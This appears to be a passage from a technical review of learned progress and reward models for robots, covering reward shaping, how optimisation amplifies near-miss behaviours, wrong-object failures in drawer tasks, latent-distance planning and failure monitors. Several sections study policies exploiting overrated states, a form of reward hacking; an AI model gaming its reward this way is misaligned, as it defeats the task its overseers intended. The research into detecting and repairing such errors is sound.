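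The results on real robots are similar. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, such as pushing in a plug, policies succeeded 60.0% of the time with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the success reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. Each combination of task and reward had only three training runs, so the results for any single task are weak evidence, but the average success rate was higher with shaping in both groups of tasks.

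How much the scores vary also matters. A version of Event2Reward trained only on the direction of change judged 59% of comparisons involving lost progress correctly, against 42% for a version trained only on elapsed time. Yet its scores typically varied by only 0.002 over a whole run, so the shaping term was almost zero compared with the success reward. A rank correlation would not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The version trained on both got 54% of the comparisons right, with scores that varied by 0.51, and gave the best policy learning on all four tasks in that comparison.

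### What stronger optimisation selects

So far the robot has had only a few states to choose from. A real policy produces many kinds of behaviour, and training makes some more frequent and others less frequent. For one common training objective, we can calculate which behaviours become more frequent.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the execution $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the total learned reward of that execution. Many methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

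$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

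Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the initial policy with every execution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose 20% of the initial policy's executions are correct and score 0.5, while the other 80% are near-misses that score 0.6. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct execution by $e^{-1}$, from 0.25 to 0.092, so the correct share falls from 20% to 8.4%. At β = 0.02, the same 0.1 difference in score reduces the correct share to 0.2%.

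Most untrained robots also fail in ways that look nothing like success. The next table starts with 20% correct executions that score 0.5, 20% near-misses that score 0.6 and 60% plain failures that score 0.1.

| Strength of optimisation | Correct | Near-miss | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| β = 0.2 | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| β = 0.1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
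| β = 0.05 | 12% | 88% | 0% |

At first, correct executions and near-misses become more common, because both score above the initial average of 0.28. The success rate starts to fall only when few plain failures are left to replace. Someone who stopped training at β = 0.2 would see the success rate rise from 20% to 33% and might conclude that the reward was sound.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this pattern in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot sometimes pulled the upper drawer further open and failed to open the middle one, which they call a wrong-object failure. Their initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. They then trained it with several rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers. The table shows the changes in percentage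 points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend roughly three to five points on either side. All five training runs with Robometer increased wrong-object failures, as did three more runs on a second machine. The control in the last row used the same initial policy, training algorithm and number of attempts, so the increase must come from the learned reward.

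Robometer and RoboReward-8B scored each attempt once, at the end, so dips in reward during the attempt could not have caused the problem. Either model's reward could have risen steadily along every expert trajectory and still produced these results.

Robometer's overall accuracy hid the error. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Wrong-object failures had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only 17% of all failures. Robometer gave them an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored well above average, so both became more common, as in the invented example.

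The published recipe carries another risk because it ends an attempt when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-object failures exceeded this threshold, but only 73% of successes did.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% under the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true opening. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true opening. Between the two trained groups, the difference in wrong-object failures is statistically clear, but the difference in success is not.

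Stronger optimisation led to more wrong-object failures and fewer successes. In another experiment, the policy was frozen and training changed only how often each of 24 fixed noise inputs was used, so it could concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. Over 64 attempts, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in another, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

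### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula requires only the initial policy's executions and their scores, so researchers can use it to spot problems before training begins. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, label and score each execution, and compare the average scores for each outcome. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they could replace, the check predicts that these failures will become more common.

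Choosing the right comparison takes some knowledge of the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other outcome, so the right comparison was with the average over all attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target, and the right comparison was with the average over correct stacks.

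For the stacking task, the check was applied to three arrangements of the cubes before training. It flagged one, and wrong-object stacks in that arrangement then rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, such stacks disappeared and success reached 88% and 84%. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies on the two tasks, although two of them were made after training. The check needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run uses 5,040.

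The formula is approximate for a policy that can learn new behaviour, because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs. For the drawer policy, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the rise measured over eight runs was 10.2 points. The check also requires someone to name the suspicious failure in advance. It would miss a failure that the initial policy never produces or that nobody thinks to label separately.

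Luo and colleagues removed the problem in simulation by resetting the objects that the instruction did not mention. After each attempt, they put these objects back in their starting places, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true opening. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the gain came from the reset. Gentler training did not fix the problem, since wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point.

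### Errors that are too high and errors that are too low

In a dip, the learned reward scores a state too low. In the first set-up of the example, with γ = 0.9, D's score could drop by nearly another 2.7 points before the best policy changed. A much smaller error is enough to change the best policy when a state scores too high. If C led to a useless state where the robot could stay, such as one in which the gripper blocks the camera, a score of 0.82 there would be enough to beat opening the drawer. Optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores, so it finds such states, whereas the policy can often pass through or around a state that scores too low.

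The goal is an exception, because if F scored below 0.60, the robot would do better to stay at E, even if every other score were right.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of missing and unearned rewards experimentally. They started with an ideal reward function that gave an agent a reward for reaching each subgoal of a task. One version left out some of these rewards, and the other kept them all but added small one-off rewards of 0.1 at random-seeming places that covered a share of the map. The unearned rewards reduced performance more than the missing ones.

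The comparison is uneven because a map has far more locations than subgoals. Covering 10% of 1,000 locations would add 100 rewards, while removing 10% of ten subgoals would remove one. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, in which rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm of falsely high rewards. Their theoretical argument still supports the view that overestimates are more harmful than underestimates, because the agent's loss of performance is bounded when the estimate never exceeds the true value, and overestimates can break that bound.

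The experiments also covered two real VLM-based rewards in three games. Pixl2R scores only the current frame, while ELLM- compares changes during the run with the instruction. DEIR, the comparison method, does not use the instruction and rewards the agent for seeing new things. Higher scores in the table are better, and the three games use different scales.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
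|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

Adding either learned reward gave worse results than adding none, although the difference was tiny in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, agents received rewards over large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. BiMI, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled too often. It tripled the Minigrid score but lowered the Crafter score, so fewer and smaller rewards do not always improve performance.

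Falsely high rewards have also hindered training on a real robot. Liang and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded 20% of the time on a pick-and-place task. Training raised its success rate to 55% with rewards from RoboReward and to 85% with rewards from Robometer. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer made the same kind of error on Luo and colleagues' drawer tasks, so a reward model that works well on one task can still fail on another.

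In a simulated comparison, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of their model. Compared with a version that learned only progress, adding failed runs to the training data raised the correlation between score and time on successful runs from 0.96 to 0.98, and agreement with the true ranking of successful and failed runs (Kendall's τ) from 0.63 to 0.92. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on failed runs. Both measures improved, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on policy learning, although ranking agreement improved far more.

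Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build the asymmetry into a method for repairing hand-written rewards. They add a learned correction to the original reward and train it on preferences between runs. When the original reward ranks two runs wrongly, the correction could raise the better run's reward or lower the worse run's, and their loss favours the latter. The method matched or beat competing methods on a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards. Because it also chooses which runs to compare in a new way, the results do not show how much of the gain came from focusing on falsely high rewards.

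### Training a second policy on the same reward

A successful policy does not prove that its reward was good. When the reward model keeps changing during training, as in Wang and colleagues' method, a new policy trained from scratch on the final version may fail to learn the task.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal has to run. They kept the number of preference labels the same but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

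More training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps, almost all the labelled behaviour came from a policy that already ran well. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained policy. Such a reward might look excellent along an expert trajectory because its labels mostly covered expert behaviour.

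McKinney and colleagues could explain another case in more detail. An agent moved between two rooms and earned rewards for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had few labels for it and sometimes gave places there a very high score. Some new policies went to these places and earned almost no true reward. When they used the average of five reward models instead, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The mistaken high scores occurred in different places in different models, so averaging lowered them. The length of training made no clear difference in these small grid tasks, which suggests that the two failures may have different causes.

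Later robot studies often include a version of this test because they freeze the reward model before policy training starts. Liang and colleagues used frozen models trained on other LIBERO tasks to train policies from scratch on two new tasks. These policies needed between a quarter and half as much experience as policies trained with the success reward alone. In *Event2Reward* and in Luo and colleagues' experiments, training started from an already trained robot policy, which is an easier test because the robot already spends much of its time in sensible states. A frozen reward can therefore train a new policy, but there is less evidence for policies trained from scratch.

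### When noise averages out

The strongest evidence that dips can be harmless comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained working policies despite noisy rewards. On the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the reward did not peak where the task was furthest along. Yet policies trained on it succeeded more often than policies trained on preferences from the benchmark's own reward.

Truly random noise would explain this easily. If the score of a state varied around the right value each time the robot visited it, the average return of every policy would stay the same. With independent noise of standard deviation σ at each step, the return from one long attempt has a standard deviation of

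$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

which is about 7σ at γ = 0.99. Averaging over 100 attempts reduces it to 0.7σ. Noise of this kind costs time but does not mislead the policy.

A frozen reward model gives the same image the same score every time, so if it scores an image 0.3 too high, another thousand visits will not correct the error. Errors at different states can still partly cancel if the robot passes through all of them. Over 100 states with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, the total error is typically about 1, or 0.01 per state. But a trained policy does not have to visit states evenly. Among 1,000 states with such errors, the largest overestimate is likely to be about 0.3, and a robot rewarded at every step can go to that state and stay there.

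Shaping can prevent this because the scores at intermediate states cancel exactly, and their errors cancel with them. Retraining the reward alongside the policy can also prevent it, because the policy's visits to a false peak produce new images for the labeller to compare, and those comparisons can correct the peak. Wang and colleagues retrained their reward throughout, which probably helped their policies learn despite the noise. They did not freeze a reward and train a second policy on it, so it is unclear whether a fixed reward with any one of their noisy curves would have been enough to train a policy.

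In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) show that a frozen, imperfect reward can also work. They used CLIP to compare an image with the current goal and with other possible goals. If the current goal's share of the match exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise it received no reward. Agents learned to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone.

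The learned reward consistently differed from the true reward, but the two rose together, and the true reward never started to fall within the training budget. Among image models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate and trained better agents. This design removes two of the problems above. Small fluctuations below the threshold have no effect, and an agent cannot gain from hovering because it receives no reward until the episode ends. Falsely high scores above the threshold are still possible, and an agent trained for longer might have exploited them.

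How accurate a reward must be depends on where its errors are. Regret, in this context, is the true return of the best policy minus that of the trained policy. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than ε in any state, it misjudges the return of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best under the learned reward can then have a regret of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

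With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2, when the highest possible return for rewards between 0 and 1 is 100.

Low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, according to a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that Luo and colleagues cite. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and the reward model is exactly right on 9,990 of them but gives the other ten a score of 1 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.001. But if the robot can reach the situation in one of those ten images and stay there, it can collect a learned return of 100 with a true return of zero.

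## What happens when the reward is used to plan, select data or stop the robot?

A learned score can affect a robot's behaviour even if nobody trains a policy on it. A planner can use the score to compare actions before the robot moves, and engineers can use it to choose which demonstrations a robot should imitate or to detect a failing attempt and stop it. A short dip in the score can matter more in these uses than in reinforcement learning, because the decision often depends on only a few neighbouring scores.

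### Looking ahead from C

A planner needs a world model to predict the outcomes of the many action sequences it proposes. The planner scores these outcomes, executes the first action of the best sequence, then observes the new state and plans again. Many planners propose sequences with the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random, keeps the best ones and samples new sequences similar to those, usually for several rounds.

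Suppose the robot in the example trace is at C and can either hold the drawer still or keep pulling it, advancing one state per step. The table compares these options for a planner with perfect predictions.

| Steps ahead | Final score, staying | Final score, pulling | Summed scores, staying | Summed scores, pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
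| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 1.85 |

The planner stays at C when it looks one step ahead. With two steps, it pulls if it scores only the final state but stays if it sums the scores. With three steps, it pulls in both cases. Summing the changes in score gives the same choice as scoring the final state, because the changes add up to the final score minus the current one (−0.20 + 0.25 = 0.05 over two steps).

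Planning again does not help a robot that has chosen to stay, since it faces the same comparison at the next step. Under reinforcement learning, crossing this dip was the better choice for any discount factor above 0.5, because the return includes rewards far beyond the dip. A planner does not count rewards past its last predicted step unless it adds an estimate of the value from there on. The size of the dip also matters less in planning than in reinforcement learning. Even if D scored 0.54, a planner that predicts only one step ahead would still stay at C.

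Zhang and colleagues warn that even an accurate progress estimator may be unsuitable for closed-loop control, in which the robot keeps acting on the latest estimate. The example trace has a rank correlation of 0.943 with progress, yet a planner looking one step ahead would never open the drawer.

Looking further ahead makes planning harder because there are more action sequences to consider. With five possible actions per step, there are 125 sequences of three steps but almost ten million sequences of ten. Errors in the world model also accumulate with every predicted step.

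### When the distance to the goal grows along the right path

Many recent planners use an image of the goal instead of a separate reward model. An encoder turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a latent, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted latent is as close as possible to the goal's latent. The negative of this distance acts as the reward for each state, so the reward falls if the distance grows along a correct path.

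*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studied this in DotWall, a simulated world where a ball must reach a goal, sometimes through a doorway into another room. The planner used a pretrained image encoder and measured distance to the goal as the mean squared difference between latents. It succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts when the goal was in the same room, but in only 6 of 25 when it was in the other room. A ball just across the wall from the goal can look close to it, even though the way to the doorway may lead away from the goal.

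They also checked the distance itself, without any predictions, by rendering the ball at every legal position in four new room layouts. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the path to the goal increased the latent distance. For pairs of positions in the opposite room, the one with the shorter path had the smaller latent distance 48.5% of the time, which is about chance.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in LeWM, a world model that learns its own encoder. The paper's simplest task, TwoRoom, also has two rooms joined by a doorway. For one goal examined closely, the rank correlation between latent distance and path length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. In every failed attempt, the agent got stuck far from the goal, in a region where the latent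 distance was lower than in the surrounding area.

A poor world model could also cause such failures, so You et al. replaced its predictions with exact outcomes from the simulator. The table gives success rates over 100 pairs of start and goal images, each pair taken from the same recording a fixed number of steps apart. The graph distance, explained below, is their remedy.

| Steps between start and goal | Latent distance, learned predictions | Latent distance, exact outcomes | Graph distance, learned predictions | Graph distance, exact outcomes |
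|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |

The planner that used latent distance had a success rate five to eight points lower when it was given exact outcomes. Searching with four times as many proposals raised success at the longest separation by no more than 3.2 points on any of four tasks. The score was therefore the main problem in TwoRoom.

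### Better distances for planning

The graph distance of You and colleagues resembles measuring a journey by road instead of in a straight line. They link each latent from the training data to its near neighbours, then add up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. For a predicted outcome $q$ and a goal $g$, the cost is

$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\left[\lVert q - v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g\rVert\right]$$

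where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are stored latents close to $q$ and $g$, and $D_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest route between them. If $q$ and $g$ are already neighbours, the planner uses the straight distance.

This changes only the score, so the encoder and the world model need no retraining. To test whether the routes caused the improvement, You et al. kept the stored latents but replaced $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between them. In the full TwoRoom evaluation, the success rate at 75 steps was 94.6% with routes and 41.3% with straight-line distances.

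The graph distance was less effective for manipulation. With start and goal 100 steps apart, the planner succeeded 74% of the time at moving a cube and 36% at pushing a T-shaped block, even with exact outcomes. You et al. suggest that contact is part of the reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. The starts and goals came from recordings used to train the world model, so the results do not show how well the graph works in unfamiliar surroundings.

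Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead trained a small network to adjust the latents before the planner compares them. The network learns from the planner's own attempts that later states in a successful run should usually be closer to the goal. Training begins with starting positions near the goal, where the original distance already works, and gradually moves outward. The planner's success rate rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. In the new layouts, the share of correct steps near the doorway that increased the distance fell from 39.2% to 15.6%. They did not run the planner in those layouts, so it is unclear how many such steps it could tolerate. Training in DotWall also took 6,121 practice attempts, and the number of starting positions needed would grow quickly in tasks with more moving parts.

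**Learned values.** Singh (2026) argues in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* that a planner needs to know how many steps away the goal is. In Singh's experiments, choosing the world model with the lowest prediction error favoured models that were worse in this respect. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, train the encoder so that distance matches a value function for reaching the goal:

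$$\lVert E(s) - E(g)\rVert \approx -V(s,g)$$

If each step before the goal carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the right-hand side is the number of steps left. The match cannot always be exact, because straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but dropping a cup takes fewer steps than picking it up.

On a perfectly straight path, every step forward reduces the distance to the end. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises bends in the sequence of latents during training. This made latent distance a better guide to path length and raised planning success on several goal-reaching tasks. However, in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWM had the straightest paths on a cube task but lower planning success, possibly because straightness describes each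 recorded path separately, while a planner also has to compare states on different paths.

**Subgoals.** A planner can also aim for a nearby target first. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes hierarchical planning, in which a high-level plan guides shorter low-level ones. In DotWall, the first target could be an image of the ball in the doorway. This might work because latent distance was reliable close to the goal in the TwoRoom measurements. However, the method needs a way to choose subgoals, and a bad one can lead the robot into a dead end.

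### Why a planner can exploit an error at once

In reinforcement learning, a robot usually has to visit a state that the reward scores too highly before training can make it return there more often. A planner can steer the robot toward such a state from the first decision, because it searches predicted outcomes for the highest score.

The planner in You and colleagues' experiments considers 300 proposals in each of 30 rounds. If all 300 proposals in a round are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring proposal will be overrated by about 0.29 on average. The cross-entropy method samples its next proposals near the highest-scoring ones, so if neighbouring states have similar errors, later rounds concentrate on the overrated region.

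A smaller error can also mislead a planner with a short horizon. At C, a planner looking one step ahead will choose any reachable state that scores above 0.55, even a useless one. With reinforcement learning at γ = 0.9, a useless state had to score about 0.82 before staying there gave a higher return than opening the drawer.

A better score also changes the robot's behaviour at the next decision. No policy has to unlearn what it learned from the old score, which is why You and colleagues could improve success without retraining.

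Planners can limit the risk by comparing only a few proposals from a trained policy. With six proposals instead of 300, the winner in the example above would be overrated by about 0.13. *Motus2* takes this approach on a real robot. Its policy proposes several short action sequences, its world model predicts the resulting images, and its value model picks the sequence to execute. Average success on two tasks rose from 65.0% to 67.5%, but this is only one more success in 40 attempts, too few to show that planning helped.

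Liang and colleagues report a larger gain from using Robometer to choose among six futures predicted by DreamZero, a world model that also proposes actions. The robot had to put an ice cream on the pink plate in a cluttered scene, and DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate. Success rose from 20% to 70% over ten trials. Choosing between plates requires only a rough score, so this result does not show that Robometer orders neighbouring states correctly. Each plan took about 28 seconds to compute, almost all of it spent on the world model.

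### Choosing which demonstrations to imitate

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. It normally gives every action the same weight, including hesitations and mistakes. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a progress model to change these weights, in a method called reward-aligned behaviour cloning.

For each recorded action sequence $i$, the method compares the progress score $\phi$ before and after the sequence, which lasts $\Delta$ time steps:

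$$\hat r_i = \phi(o_{t+\Delta}) - \phi(o_t)$$

The change in score determines the weight of that sequence in training:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \hat r_i > \kappa \\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\hat r_i - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\, 0,\, 1\right) & 0 \le \hat r_i \le \kappa \\ 0 & \hat r_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a small positive threshold, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the changes, and "clip" keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

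If each sequence in the example trace advances the drawer by one state, the five changes in score are 0.20, 0.25, −0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. With κ = 0.1, their weights are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the policy learns nothing from the correct movement between C and D. Even a fall of 0.001 would have given that movement a weight of zero, whereas a sequence with no change in score would have a weight of about 0.28.

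The damage depends on whether the false fall happens at the same point each time. If falls occur at random in 10% of sequences, the other demonstrations still provide plenty of examples of each movement. If the score always falls at the same point, perhaps because the arm hides the handle there, the method removes that movement from every demonstration, and the policy may never learn how to get past that point.

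Longer sequences can prevent this. If each sequence covers two states, the changes in the example are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.55, so none is negative. The two sequences that include the dip keep a weight of about 0.25.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on folding T-shirts with a real two-armed robot. Every run started from the same pretrained policy, and 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality were available. The table gives successes in 12 attempts after 40,000 training steps. ReWiND is an earlier progress model trained on elapsed time.

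| Training data | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, with weights from ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, with weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

Weighting the training data by SARM's progress scores clearly helped. It also worked better than selecting the fastest demonstrations, which may leave out careful work such as checking whether the shirt is flat enough to fold.

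The difference between SARM and ReWiND suggests that a better progress model produces better weights, although 12 attempts are too few to establish this for either task alone. In a separate test, SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 robot attempts as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 27 for ReWiND. The weighting experiment does not isolate the effect of false falls, because a model whose progress estimate keeps rising during mistakes would also produce poor weights.

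Engineers can also select whole segments, which makes one false fall less damaging. Liang and colleagues divided recordings of mixed activities into 615 segments and, for each of five tasks, retrieved the 100 whose Robometer scores correlated best with time. A false fall can push a good segment down the ranking, but it does not remove the same movement from every segment. They trained policies for two of the tasks, and these succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained with the best alternative retrieval method.

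### Stopping the robot

A monitor tracks the progress score during an attempt and raises an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. Liang and colleagues calculate the Pearson correlation between Robometer's score and time over a sliding window of recent frames, and flag a failure as soon as the correlation drops below a threshold. In their illustrated examples, the threshold is −0.5 and the window is usually five frames.

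The dip in the example trace would not trigger this alarm. The correlation is 0.82 over A to E and 0.83 over B to F, because the other scores rise. But if the camera captured more frames during the same dip, with scores of 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, the correlation over those five frames would be −1, and a monitor that stops the robot at the first alarm would halt a good attempt. Correlation ignores the size of a change, so a steady fall from 0.550 to 0.546 would have the same effect.

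False alarms can also occur when the score is flat. While the gripper is travelling to the handle, a correct progress score may hardly change, so small random errors determine the correlation. If the errors in five frames are independent and normally distributed, the correlation falls below −0.5 about 20% of the time. Over 25 such frames, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two thirds if the windows do not overlap, and higher if they do. Requiring a minimum drop in the score would avoid most of these alarms, but it could also delay detection of a slow failure.

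Liang and colleagues measured how well several models detected failures in 100 real robot attempts, 30 of which succeeded. The table shows the average results. A false alarm is a successful attempt that a model classified as a failure.

| Model | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 0% |
| Robometer | 77% | 30% |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 37% |
| VLAC | 95% | 90% |

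Robometer's false-alarm rate varied widely between tasks. It was zero for pouring pebbles, moving a spoon and stirring a pot, but 44% for folding a towel and 50% for pulling out a tissue. The rates for the seven tasks average about 21%, so the published 30% probably pools all successful attempts. The individual rates are very uncertain because each task had only about four successes.

Some of these alarms may not come from errors in the score. If a robot loses its grip, recovers and succeeds, the monitor has correctly detected a setback, but the attempt still counts as a false alarm. But the test may understate how often a live monitor would interrupt good work. It classified an attempt as successful if Robometer's success probability was high enough, even if the correlation had dropped earlier. A live monitor that stopped the robot at the first drop would end such an attempt before the probability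 could get that high.

False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when the robot fails less often. In the test, 70% of the attempts failed. If only 10 of 100 attempts failed, a monitor with Robometer's average rates would catch about eight of them but would also flag 27 of the 90 successful attempts. More than three quarters of its alarms would then be false.

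## Can training make the reward follow real progress?

A progress score can drop while the task is advancing (a false fall), as it does from C to D in the example trace, or climb when the task has stalled or gone backwards (a false rise). Training can remove most false falls on ordinary demonstrations, but the easiest ways of doing so make false rises more likely.

### Making the score rise on demonstrations

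The order of frames in a successful video needs no labelling. Several methods build a reward from this order, and they differ in how much of the video's timing the model has to reproduce.

Elapsed-time labels, which give frame $t$ of a video the target $t/T$, demand the most. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, apply the same idea to pairs of frames. Their model sees frames $u$ and $v$ from a video of $T$ frames and predicts the share of the video that lies between them:

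$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

Frame pairs in reverse order have negative targets, so the model also learns to recognise backward movement. The reward for a step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it. Neighbouring frames therefore matter most, so training favours small gaps by picking a gap of $\Delta$ frames with probability proportional to $1/\Delta$.

After training on 100 videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, the learned reward had a VOC (the rank correlation between scores and time order) of 0.89 to 1.00 on new expert videos, with the lowest value for opening a drawer. Policies trained on this reward and a success signal did best on nine of the ten tasks. On nine tasks, they also beat policies trained on the benchmark's own detailed reward.

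Frame ranking demands less. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, treat the later of two frames from the same video as the preferred one and fit a score $u(s)$ with the Bradley–Terry model. With the score of the first frame set to zero, the probability that a state is further along than the start is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}$$

The labels say which frame comes later but not by how much, so a slow demonstration and a fast one teach the same order. Expert videos also contain no information about states that experts never visit, and a policy could exploit errors there. Yang and colleagues therefore train a classifier $D(s)$ to distinguish expert frames from the robot's own, and use the reward

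$$r(s) = p(s)\left(\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the classifier gives a frame a 20% chance of coming from an expert and α = 1, the reward is a quarter of $p(s)$. Robots learned tabletop tasks from video with this method, in simulation and on a real arm.

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, predict relative position. Their model sees a starting frame $i$, a current frame $j$ and a goal frame $g$, and learns the target

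$$\delta = \frac{j-i}{g-i}$$

The model outputs a normal distribution with mean μ, and the reward is μ minus 0.4 times the distribution's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This penalty can make the reward fall even when the task is progressing. Doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69 to the entropy, which lowers the reward by 0.28. If the arm hid the handle during the move from C to D and the standard deviation doubled as a result, the penalty would outweigh the progress.

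To limit false rises on unfamiliar behaviour, Ayalew and colleagues also train the model on the robot's own attempts. Where it predicts μ for an attempt, they train it to output 0.9μ, while continuing to train it on expert videos. On most of the six Meta-World tasks tested, policies trained on this reward collected more of the benchmark's reward than three earlier methods. For opening a drawer and hammering a nail, they overtook the others within 10% of the training budget.

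The correction lowers the score of everything the robot does, including what it does well. If ten rounds took full effect with no expert data to counteract them, a correct score of 0.8 would shrink to 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.28. On the target-reaching task, returns peaked early and then declined, and the decline was smaller without the correction. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction was penalising a robot that had already learned the task.

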